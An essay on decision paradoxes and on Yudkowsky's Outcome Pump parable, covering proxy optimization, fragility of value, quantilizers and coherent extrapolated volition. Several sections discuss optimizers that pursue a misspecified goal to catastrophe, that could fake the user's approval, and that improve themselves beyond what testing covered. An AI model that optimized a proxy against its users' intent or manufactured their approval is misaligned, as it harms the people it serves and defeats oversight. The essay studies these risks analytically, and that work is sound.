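Ivan tells Bill not to bother with the coin and asks for his dollar. If Bill had taken only the first n bets, his expected gain would have been 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which rises towards $2 as n grows. But that gain depends on an ever smaller chance of an ever larger prize. With the first ten bets, he has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, and otherwise he almost always loses $1. If he takes all the bets, no outcome of the coin leaves him ahead.

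Bartha, Barker and Hájek compare Eve's position to having intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many of them use it to argue that such preferences are irrational. Eve's preferences do not go round in a circle. She likes two pieces better than one, three better than two, and any finite number better than all of them. But suppose she starts with all the pieces and pays 1 unit of utility to exchange them for the first piece alone. She then pays 1/8 to add the second, which is worth 1/4 to her, then 1/16 to add the third, and so on. After infinitely many swaps she has every piece again, and has paid

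1 + (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …) = 1.25

Her utility has fallen from −9 to −10.25. Bartha, Barker and Hájek examine several possible solutions, including binding, and conclude that if these fail, the puzzle shows that money pump arguments are invalid. Being open to a money pump would then not prove that somebody is irrational, because a person with no obvious defect of rationality would be open to one.

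Eve could also try predicting her own choices and revising her predictions as she deliberates. In a simpler version of the puzzle, the first refusal ends the offers. If Eve expects to refuse some later piece, she should take the present one, because it is safe. If she expects to take all the later pieces, she should refuse this one and stay in the Garden. No set of predictions fits this rule. If she expects to take every piece, she should refuse each of them. If she expects to refuse piece 100, say, she must expect to take every piece from 101 onwards if offered. But then she should refuse piece 101 if she reaches it, which contradicts that expectation. The rule has no fixed point, like the liar sentence, although none of her predictions refers to itself.

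Bartha, Barker and Hájek let Eve assign probabilities to her predictions and adjust them step by step. They prove that these probabilities can stop changing only if she is completely certain about every choice. She can then settle on stopping at piece 100. However, their updating rule never changes a prediction that is already certain, so she would keep to any stopping point she was sure of, however badly it fitted the rest of her reasoning.

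### The bottle imp

Eve and Donald get into trouble because there is no last deal. In a story from Stevenson's *Island Nights' Entertainments*, the trouble arises because there is a last deal. An imp in a bottle grants its owner any wish except a longer life, but whoever dies owning the bottle burns in Hell forever. The owner can get rid of it only by selling it for less than he paid, in coined money; otherwise it comes back to him. The devil first sold it for millions of dollars, and the price has fallen to $50 by the time Keawe, a Hawaiian sailor, buys it in San Francisco.

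Backward induction means starting with the last possible move and working back to the first. Suppose the smallest coin is one cent and everyone fears Hell more than they want wishes.

1. Someone who pays one cent cannot resell the bottle, because there is no lower price. So nobody will pay one cent.
2. Someone who pays two cents can resell it only for one cent, and nobody will pay that. So nobody will pay two cents.
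3. In general, if nobody will pay any price below n cents, someone who pays n cents will be stuck with the bottle. So nobody will pay n cents either.

The argument therefore rules out every price, including $50. Futility Closet's *Hard Bargaining* (2009) notes that most people would still consider $1,000 a reasonable price for a genie, and asks who is right. Weisstein, in *Bottle Imp Paradox*, agrees with the buyers in practice, since at a reasonably high price a buyer can always find someone to sell to.

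The induction assumes that everyone is sensible and also that buyers know how other buyers will reason. The person offered the bottle for two cents has to know that nobody will pay one cent. The person offered it for three cents has to know that the two-cent buyer knows this, and so on. At a price of $50, the argument requires thousands of layers of knowledge about other people's knowledge, and a buyer who doubts any of them may reasonably expect to resell.

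In the story, the last step fails too. Keawe sells the bottle to a friend but catches leprosy just after getting engaged to a woman named Kokua. He tracks down the bottle, whose owner paid two cents for it, and buys it for one so that he can be cured and marry her, though he expects to go to Hell. Kokua then tells him about the French centime, worth about a fifth of a cent, so they sail to Tahiti, where four lower prices are possible. Nobody there wants the bottle. To take Keawe's place, Kokua secretly gets an old man to buy it from him for four centimes, then buys it from the old man for three. When Keawe finds out, he sends a drunken boatswain to buy it from her for two, intending to buy it back for one. But the boatswain answers Keawe's warning about Hell with "I reckon I'm going anyway," and keeps the bottle because he likes the rum it provides.

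A single buyer like this breaks the induction. If a damned man will pay one cent, it is safe to pay two cents, as long as you can find him, and so it is safe to pay three. Suppose one person in 1,000 would buy at the lowest price, and an owner can approach 5,000 people before he dies. His chance of meeting no such person is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That may still be too high if the penalty is eternal, but he can reduce it by approaching more people, whereas the induction made damnation certain.

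Kukushkin (2015), in *Robert Louis Stevenson's Bottle Imp*, treats the bottle as a simplified financial pyramid, in which each participant gains by finding someone to take his place and the last one loses. He adds an arbitrarily small probability of a bailout, which would give the last participant the same gain as everyone else. He shows that joining can then be rational if people also have suitably different private information and enough steps remain. If everybody knew only that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bailout, the last participant would still refuse, and the induction would proceed as before.

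Buyers may also fail to carry out the induction, or expect others to fail. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) studies more than 40 years of contestants on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. The contestants take turns in a game with everything in view, and could find the best strategy by working backwards. As the title indicates, they often don't, even with a lot of money at stake. A bottle-owner would have more time to think than a contestant, but he needs only one buyer who hasn't thought it through.

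The induction also fails if people can halve the price forever. Starting from $50, the price falls below one cent after thirteen halvings, but it can always be halved again, so there is no last sale from which the induction can start. Every owner can escape if the next person buys. If everyone in an endless chain buys, they all get their wishes and nobody goes to Hell. The first loses $25, the second $12.50, the third $6.25, and so on, so together they lose $50.

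That doesn't prove that anyone will buy. Everybody will buy if they expect the next person to buy, and refuse if they expect the next person to refuse, so either expectation would turn out to be right. Hofstadter's endless chain of genies had the same two consistent answers and nothing to decide between them. If there is a smallest coin, the induction rules out the chain of buyers, so everybody refuses.

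Stevenson's rule about coined money is there to stop the halving, but "at a loss" is not entirely clear either. If the value of money changes between two sales, an owner might sell the bottle for fewer coins than he paid, even though those coins are worth more in total. The bottle comes back to him only if the imp measures the price by the coins' value rather than their number.

Even if the price can be halved forever, there may eventually be nobody left to buy the bottle. If everyone knew the last possible day for a sale, they could start the induction from that day instead of from the smallest coin. A buyer on the last day would be stuck with the bottle, so nobody would buy then, and so nobody would buy the day before, and so on. If nobody knows the date, the induction has no starting point, and a buyer has to judge whether there is enough time to find another buyer.

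## The rescue wish that kills: Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump is the time-resetting device in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. All of its danger comes from what its owner asks for, whereas the owner of Stevenson's bottle risks Hell whatever he wishes for.

In the essay, a man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building and his aged mother is inside. He can't go in, and nobody would hear him shout, but he has an Outcome Pump in his pocket. It doesn't understand English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photo of his mother's head and shoulders, and the software picks out the rest of her body because it is attached to them. He sets the pump to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast hurls her shattered body into the air.

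### How the pump works

The pump's user gives each possible outcome x a reset probability r(x), which is the chance that time resets if x happens. If P(x) is the probability of x without the pump, the chance that x happens and the pump lets it stand is P(x) × (1 − r(x)). Let Z be the sum of these products over all outcomes. With probability 1 − Z, time resets and everything starts again with the same odds, so the final probability of x is

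P(x)(1 − r(x)) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = P(x)(1 − r(x)) / Z

Since Z is the same for every outcome, an outcome's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance of no reset. (In the essay, physicists hold that futures containing a reset are inconsistent and never happen, so the user isn't killing earlier versions of himself. The formula is the same either way.)

In Yudkowsky's example, the pump resets with probability 99% if a fair coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. The probability of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The user can also ask for as much of something as possible without knowing how much that is. For a machine that spits out money, he could set the reset probability at 99.999999% for $10, 99.99999% for $100, and so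 on, so that each tenfold increase in the money makes an outcome ten times as likely to avoid a reset.

The man's wish for distance works in the same way. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability without the pump | Chance of no reset | Product | Probability with the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion throws her out | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | 99% |
| Firefighters escort her out | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
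| She stays inside | about 0.99 | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 0.01% |

The explosion starts out 10,000 times less likely than the escort, but it is a million times more likely to stand because it sends her so much further. It therefore ends up 100 times more likely than the escort. His mother's chance of leaving with the firefighters was 1% before he used the pump, and it is still about 1% afterwards.

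No malice or malfunction caused this outcome. The scanners found the right woman and measured her distance correctly. The man wanted her to live, and he asked for distance because people who are further from a fire are usually safer. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of such stand-ins, such as test scores for education and step counts for health, and discusses when maximizing them does harm. Distance is a good guide to safety among the ways people normally leave buildings, but the pump can also produce outcomes that nobody had in mind, for which distance is no longer a good guide.

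Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds safe because people never consider plans they would find appalling. He compares the man to some early biologists who expected animals to restrain their breeding if evolution favoured groups with small populations. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would use themselves.

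### The Regret Button

The pump has a safety feature, an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every setting automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button. The man has barely started to reach for it when a flaming beam falls on him and kills him.

The button removes only the futures in which he presses it, so an explosion he would regret can still happen if something stops him from pressing. Suppose a falling beam or a faint stops him after one explosion in ten. The explosion's product in the table then falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹, which is still ten times the firefighters' 10⁻¹⁰. In nearly all the remaining explosions he can't press the button, so the safety feature has greatly raised the chance that an explosion harms him too.

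If something stopped the user from pressing the button after only one explosion in 1,000, the product would fall to 10⁻¹¹, and the firefighters would be ten times as likely as the explosion. So the button is worth having for accidents that leave the user shaken but unhurt, though it works worst for accidents that kill him.

### Patching the wish

The man could tell the pump to reset any future that scatters the building over too large an area. In Yudkowsky's continuation, his mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A fall doesn't take her very far, so the pump would favour it only if a fall was already much more likely than a rescue. That is quite possible if no firefighters are near.

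The essay opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to write wishes that a malicious genie couldn't exploit. Version 1.1 of their wish for immortality asks for protection from any illness or injury that causes pain or disability "for more than ten days consecutively or fifteen days in any year". That clause allows fifteen days of agony a year, which adds up to about 41 years in every thousand.

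Yudkowsky imagines how the project would word a wish for the fire. The wisher asks the genie to move his mother, defined as the woman who gave birth to him and shares half his genes, outside the boundaries of the nearest burning building. The genie must not do this by exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that there are no boundaries, or waiting until the fire is over and a rescue worker carries out the body.

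The list of patches has no natural end, because each patch forbids an event and leaves out the reason for forbidding it. Yudkowsky compares this patching to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. Covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000 entries, while a single rule for addition covers them all. Even if only twenty yes-or-no features of a rescue mattered, there would be more than a million combinations to judge.

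A better patch would replace "far from the building" with "alive", which rules out both the explosion and the broken neck. But the man also cares about her state of mind and whether she is badly burned. He would rather a fireman led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, though he would prefer the monster to her death. If a wormhole dropped her on a desert island, she would be alive and well but cut off from everyone she knows. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky also asks about a convicted murderer, two murderers, and every surviving copy of Bach's "Little Fugue in G Minor".

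### Two claims about values

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He is claiming both that a full description of a person's values is long and that leaving out any part of them is dangerous.

The claim about length draws on Kolmogorov complexity, a computer science term for the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Yudkowsky accepts that some finite program would reproduce all of the man's judgements, but he thinks it would be far from short. In 2024 he added a note saying that this was the essay's point, not whether machines could understand human values. People still dispute what the essay implies for language models. His questions about dogs and fugues show that many things matter to us, but a simple principle could still lie behind our answers. A hedonist could say that pleasure and pain account for all of them.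 Yudkowsky denies that our values reduce to happiness. Even if they did, the man would have to describe happiness to a device that works by matching photographs.

The claim about danger needs a separate argument. A man who cared only about his mother's survival would have very simple values, and the wish for distance would still kill her. An ordinary man could leave Bach out of his wish without much risk, since hardly any way of leaving a burning building destroys every copy of a fugue. One reader of the essay made a similar point about a wish for a long life. A genie might have to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The reader wasn't sure which he would prefer, so he would hardly mind if the genie chose wrongly, but he would mind a great deal if it turned him into a fungal colony.

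So the wisher has to know which omissions are harmless and which are fatal. Yudkowsky would reply that the wisher can't know this, because he can't foresee the path the genie will take and so doesn't know which of his values will be at stake.

### Pumps without limits

Yudkowsky's later essay *Value is Fragile* extends the claim about danger to the whole future. Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research tested that claim mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They imagine researchers who train an AI system until its values pass some test of how similar they are to human values, after which the system optimizes the world without limit. Optimizing here means making outcomes more probable the more the system values them, so the Outcome Pump is an example. Their illustrative version, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies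 an outcome's old probability by e^(λv), where v is the outcome's value and λ is the optimizing power. A pump does the same if its chance of not resetting is proportional to e^(λv).

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, their informal account of the work, describes two trains approaching a junction where the system controls a switch for each. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The system's values are the same except for the crash, which it values at 1. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the average value to people changes as follows.

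| Optimizing power λ | Using human values | Using the system's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00004 |

One wrong entry out of four does almost no harm at low power but makes a crash practically certain at high power. The damage would be easier to limit if people valued some outcome at 1, the highest value allowed. The crash could then at most tie with that outcome, and unlimited optimization might lead to either. In general, the more outcomes people value at 1, the more errors they can tolerate.

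Their result is harsher when outcomes form a continuous range. Even if the system's values can differ noticeably from human ones only on an arbitrarily small share of outcomes, they can still have a narrow spike at the worst outcome, which unlimited optimization will find.

They also show that a complete list of values isn't enough, because the weights on those values must be right too. In their example, a system runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its goals correctly include both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Likewise, a pump whose goals included the mother's health but gave far more weight to her distance from the building might still blow the building up.

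These results only partly support Yudkowsky. They show that a disastrous set of values *can* pass the test, but not that it is likely to. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that the spike is an unnatural construction, and that an optimist could reasonably expect training not to produce one. The theorems also concern what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, while the man needs only enough power to get one person out of a building.

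### An easier request

A reader of the essay argued that only very improbable wishes are unsafe. People leave burning buildings with firefighters much more often than explosions throw them out, so if a wish allows both outcomes equally, the firefighters are more likely. The reader suggested telling the pump to accept any future in which the mother is more than 100 metres away in twenty minutes, and to reset the others with probability 0.999.

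With the earlier figures, the escort now has a product of 0.01, the explosion 0.000001, and staying inside about 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. These add up to Z = 0.011, so the probability of the escort is 91% and that of the explosion is about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. The mother will probably be fine, even though the man's wish doesn't mention her health, the dog or Bach.

The reader contrasted this with a wish for her to be 100 metres away in *five seconds*, with a reset probability of 0.999999 if she isn't. Firefighters can't get her that far away in time. The explosion's product is still 0.000001 and the product for everything else is about the same, so she has an even chance of dying in the blast.

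Dividing by Z makes an outcome at most 1/Z times as likely as it was, or about 91 times for the twenty-minute wish. A horrible outcome that was a million times less likely than a normal rescue remains a million times less likely, even though the man never mentioned it. This limits Yudkowsky's claim about danger, because the wisher can safely leave out many of his values if he asks for something that usually happens in ways he would accept.

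It is hard to know what usually happens, because P(x) has to come from physics, not from what the user expects or from statistics about other fires. If the nearest fire engine is half an hour away, an escort within twenty minutes may require an enormous coincidence. A second reader thought the pump might find it easier to arrange a slight local rise in temperature that set off a chain reaction than an early fire engine. A third thought the easiest change might be a fault in the sensors, or a tiny disturbance in a firefighter's brain that made him set out sooner. He also suggested that the parable is weaker if the pump draws on such a strange distribution, because then the problem lies with the machine and not the wish. That seems fair, but the man has only this machine, and he can't look up P(x) before he presses Enter.

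### Limits on scope

Even a modest wish can have side effects far away. In another exchange under the essay, one reader imagined a dam bursting a few hundred metres upriver. The water puts out the fire and carries the mother away from the building, possibly alive, then destroys a town ten miles downstream. A critic replied that very few events start small and end so badly, and saw no reason the pump would select them.

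The formula mostly supports the critic. A disaster that doesn't affect whether the mother gets out is as likely as before. One that helps her get out becomes at most 91 times as likely under the twenty-minute wish. If the dam had a one-in-a-billion chance of bursting in that time, the wish raises it to less than one in ten million. With 10,000 people in the town, the expected number of extra deaths is below 0.001, while the mother's chance of survival rises by 90 percentage points. With the five-second wish, the multiplier is about 500,000, and the townspeople would have good reason to object.

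The man could also try to limit the side effects directly. A reader named Eric suggested that the pump should displace a weight of material as close as possible to the mother's. This would rule out the explosion and the flood. But a fall from a window displaces nothing except the mother, so it would meet the condition exactly.

Yudkowsky says that if a request is too improbable, the pump breaks down before the outcome occurs. In the formula, a breakdown is another outcome, and its chance of no reset is 1 because a broken pump can't reset anything. This makes a less reliable pump safer for a reckless user. If the pump breaks down on one run in 10,000, the twenty-minute wish is hardly affected, because 0.0001 is small compared with 0.011. For the five-second wish, 0.0001 is 100 times the explosion's 0.000001, so the pump will almost certainly break and leave the mother with her original 1%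 chance.

The same idea helps with another repair, in which a reader reversed the Regret Button so that the pump resets everything unless a satisfied user enters a long password. This wish is very short, and it brings in the man's values by relying on his judgement instead of describing it. If a beam crushes him, he can't enter the password, so the pump resets. The reader admitted that the pump might rewire the man's brain to make him hate his mother, but thought a proper rescue far more likely.

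A proper rescue is more likely than a false report as long as it is reasonably likely to begin with. If its probability were one in a billion, and the probability that somebody would wrongly convince the man that she was safe were one in ten million, the pump would favour the false report by 100 to 1. Another commenter suggested that the user should also signal satisfaction if a die came up six a fixed number of times in a row. Six sixes have a probability of 1 in 46,656, so the pump would almost always produce them rather than a false report, and the man would know that he had asked for too much.

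### Favouring ordinary outcomes

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a general method for favouring ordinary options, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, for example, the top 10% or 1%.

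An action in the top 10% becomes at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of choosing an action at random from that distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on harm does better. The designer doesn't have to list the possible harms in advance, so the guarantee also covers harm to values that the designer forgot.

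Applied to the fire, the method ranks outcomes by distance, with the explosion first, the escort second and staying inside last.

| Share it chooses from | Escort | Explosion | Stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.001% | 90% |
| Top 1% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Top 0.0001% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The wish is still for distance, the one that killed her before. At the top 1%, it saves her almost every time.

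*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The picker will probably be all right, even without inspecting any of them. But the paper also points out that shrinking the share seems to improve performance until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, going from 10% to 1% is a great improvement, but a user who took that as encouragement and kept shrinking the share would kill his mother. He also needs a base distribution that he can trust, which is the same difficulty as knowing P(x).

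MIRI also mentions that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have extreme results, and in repeated games. The limit of 100 applies to a single choice. Over ten choices in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so the limit gives very little protection. Quantilizing over whole plans would be safer, if the user could rank them.

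### Technology refined for its users

Eric, who wanted the pump to displace no more than the mother's weight, also made a broader objection. He argued that engineers design technology for a purpose and improve it at each stage until users can control what it does, and that customers would not pay for a pump that was liable to destroy their families and surroundings. On this view, the essay gets its result by giving the man a finished device that never went through this development.

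Another reader predicted that such development would lead the manufacturer to build in penalties for common kinds of harm, such as dangerous heat, long falls and people moving at high speed. If the pump could not avoid these penalties, it would do nothing, even if that meant letting someone die, and most wishes would have no effect. This product is quite believable, and it would at least not have thrown the mother into the air.

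Other readers replied that improvement by trial and error involves errors, and that people died while engineers were learning to make explosives and fast vehicles safe. Yudkowsky himself answered that a powerful enough Outcome Pump can produce a more powerful one, which can do the same. Once the pump becomes stronger than its users, what they learned from testing the weaker version may no longer apply. He thinks the same thing happened to natural selection when it produced human beings.

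This answers Eric only if somebody uses a pump to get a better pump. Most people trying to save a relative from a fire would not do that, but manufacturers would have an obvious reason to try. *Embedded Agency* raises a related worry that nothing in particular makes a quantilizer keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI is more hopeful, because handing a decision to a maximizer may count as a bizarre action that a quantilizer would rarely choose.

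The pump's tendency to break down also gives some protection. A stronger pump appearing spontaneously is so improbable that the old one would fail first. But an engineer having a good idea about pumps is much more likely, and the old pump could easily make that happen.

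## The wish for what one should wish for

Most of the repairs to the rescue wish try to make an indifferent device safer, but Yudkowsky would rather have a different genie. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he sorts genies into three kinds: those to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, such as the Outcome Pump, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent.

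The wish has two readings. In the first, the genie already judges outcomes as the wisher does and only has to act on that judgement. In the second, he has to work out what an improved version of the wisher would ask for.

### A genie who already agrees

If the genie already shares the wisher's values, the wish adds nothing. Yudkowsky agrees that a genie that shares all of the wisher's criteria would not need to hear a wish, and he thinks that only such a genie is safe.

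This is true only if the genie also knows the facts. A mother may care about her son exactly as he would like her to and still not know that he wants chocolate ice cream today. When he tells her, she learns something that changes what she buys.

Sharing values also has to mean more than copying desires. If Achilles wants ten bottles of beer for himself, a genie that copied this desire would want ten bottles for itself, when Achilles needs it to want him to have them. And if the beer has gone bad without Achilles knowing, a genie that copied his opinion of the beer would make the same mistake.

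### The fully informed self

Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple example of such a mistake in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. A friend could advise him, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The friend could also let him have the empty box, so that he learns to choose more carefully.

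Philosophers have used the same idea to define what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that compares their accounts with Yudkowsky's, explains why several of them ask what a fully informed version of you would want *you* to do. Wanting something does not make it good for you, since you may want to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains bleach. What your informed self would want for herself is not a reliable guide either. She has no wish to look up when a film starts, because she already knows, but you may need to.

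The definitions differ in detail:

- **Henry Sidgwick** (1874) considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.
- **Richard Brandt** (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or be a product of it. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he defined this as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information".
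- **John Harsanyi** (1982) looked to the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind that most favours rational choice.
- **Peter Railton** (1986), whom Loeb (1995) quotes, identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue". The person must be considering his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He must also make no errors of thought and no mistakes about the means to his ends.

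Rosati (1995) calls accounts of this family "Ideal Advisor" accounts and notes that they need refining, because not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good. Such a person might want herself to die for her children, for example. So a man who asks for what he *should* wish for ought to say whether he means what is best for him or what is best overall. The two could differ if a stranger may die in the rescue of his mother.

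### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the first goal for a very powerful AI. Extrapolating a volition means working out how someone's wishes would develop under certain changes. CEV does this for humanity as a whole. The first four conditions in the table are the changes, and the other four govern how to use the result.

| Condition | What it means |
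|---|---|
| We "knew more" | Fred asks for box B. |
| We "thought faster" | With another week to think, someone with an elaborate scheme for reaching a banana would find a simple one. |
| We "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve, because it comes from a hatred he would like to outgrow. |
| We "had grown up farther together" | People influence one another, instead of each deciding alone in a padded cell. |
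| The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" | If the future depends on decisions people have not made yet, their options stay open. |
| Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere" | A strong, clear preference of 10% of people can counter a weak, confused one of 60%. |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A desire counts only if the person would want it to count. |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure may rewrite or replace itself. |

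In a comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky explains why "should" is not enough. A chess program can't calculate anything from an instruction to make good moves, but it can from a definition of which positions count as a win, even if no computer is fast enough to search every line of play. He wants to give "should" a definition that an AI can calculate from in the same way. The AI builds an accurate model of how a person decides, replaces the person's beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. This handles the bleach case easily, but it is much harder if the person's beliefs and values can't be separated cleanly, and Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of a human being to be very messy.

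### Whether there is one answer

The idealized wisher's answer may depend on how the genie idealizes him. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He claims, among other things, that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.

Suppose Perrault's woodcutter tries a year at court and a year in a monastery. The monastery bores him if he goes to court first, and the court disgusts him if he starts in the monastery. His advice depends on the order, even though he has tried both lives either way. With ten lives to try, there are 3,628,800 possible orders.

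The genie could erase the woodcutter's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. A man who recalls the monastery together with nine other lives may be unable to see it as he did when he was a monk. The process might also drive him mad.

Rosati doubts that the required adviser is possible. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with ice cream. Choosing licorice over peach leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he had no personality of his own with which to prefer one.

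Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts that require *all* information about a person's options. An account that required only what the person is capable of knowing might avoid her objections. That limit seems sensible for a genie too, but it doesn't determine whether the woodcutter goes to court first.

Another reply is that some lives can't be compared. A reader of *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, pointed out that a good definition of baldness should leave some heads undecided. Likewise, if some informed versions of the woodcutter recommend the court and others the monastery, perhaps neither life is better for him. This is a good defence of the philosophical accounts, which don't have to choose a life for him, but the genie does. He can safely pick either life only if neither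 group of woodcutters would be appalled by the other's recommendation.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The genie simulates versions of the wisher that have developed in different ways, and some of them vote and trade votes. This needs no amnesia. However, the result depends on which versions get a seat, and if most of the wisher's possible lives would drive him mad, random selection would fill the parliament mostly with mad versions of him. One reader also asked why voting should settle disagreements within a person when people do not accept it as the final answer to disagreements between them.

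The wisher could choose the procedure himself, as the condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" suggests. But his actual self may choose badly, and his idealized self can't choose until the genie already has a way to idealize him. A procedure is a fixed point if the self it produces would recommend it, but too many procedures meet this condition for it to settle the choice. For example, if a genie brainwashed the woodcutter into caring only about sausages, the woodcutter would be grateful and recommend the same treatment.

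Yudkowsky answers that one has to start somewhere. Programmers would write a first procedure good enough to find out what procedure people would prefer. He acknowledges that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions or to much the same one.

He would also have the AI check for signs that it has no clear answer. A volition has *spread* if it is unpredictable and *muddle* if it contradicts itself. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

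An uncertain volition can still justify a veto. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the end of the paper he is less sure that such rules belong in the first procedure, because requiring broad agreement could make a bad start hard to correct.

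### Advice from a stranger

Even a definite answer may not suit the person who asked. In Norlin's example of Rosati's other argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and so may want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what this adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

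In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to a related objection by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. If the woman would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to something she already cares about. If she has no such ideal, Rosati's objection still stands.

Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it a great idea, and he doesn't want the genie to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would judge the lives he might lead by his current values, rather than let each possible self argue for its own life. This gives him an adviser whose values he recognizes, but it also limits what he can learn. The monk's insights would count only as far as the woodcutter already cared about such things.

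Sobel's most alarming objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might think the actual person better off dead. One reader replied that the adviser would more sensibly recommend raising the person to its own level, since whoever created the adviser evidently knows how to make such a being. That is better than death, but it is still a drastic change, and the person may have wanted only something modest, such as a farm.

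Yudkowsky suspects that the adviser errs by judging lives as gains or losses relative to its own. People typically weigh a loss two to two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, the person's life 10 and death 0. If losses count double, the person's life counts as −180 and death as −200, so the adviser should still prefer the person's life. It recommends death only if it also treats death as neutral rather than as a loss. Yudkowsky proposes that the adviser value the outcomes themselves, which would make the person's life, at 10, better than death, at 0.

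### Wanting not to want

In the 2012 discussion of the wish one would make after infinitely many tries, one participant preferred a wish that did not involve hypothetical selves. He would ask the genie to maximize his present, actual utility function without changing it, or in plain language, "Give me what I want, not what I think I want."

Another participant found this frightening. He had noticed that he felt more empathy for people he was attracted to. A world in which nearly everyone else was a second-class citizen would horrify him, but he feared that a genie might infer from his feelings that he wanted such a world, and so satisfy a desire he wished he didn't have.

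The first participant replied that if such a world horrified him, he must prefer the present one, and that preference was part of his utility function too. Nor did a wish for some inequality mean that he wanted as much as possible. Suppose x measures the privilege of attractive people, from 0 for equality to 1 for the world he dreads. If his bias adds 4x to his utility and his horror subtracts 5x², the total is

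4x − 5x²

At x = 1 this is −1, so he prefers equality to the world he dreads. But the total is highest at x = 0.4, where it is 0.8. The genie would therefore create a moderately unfair world, which the wisher would still reject if he wanted to have no such bias.

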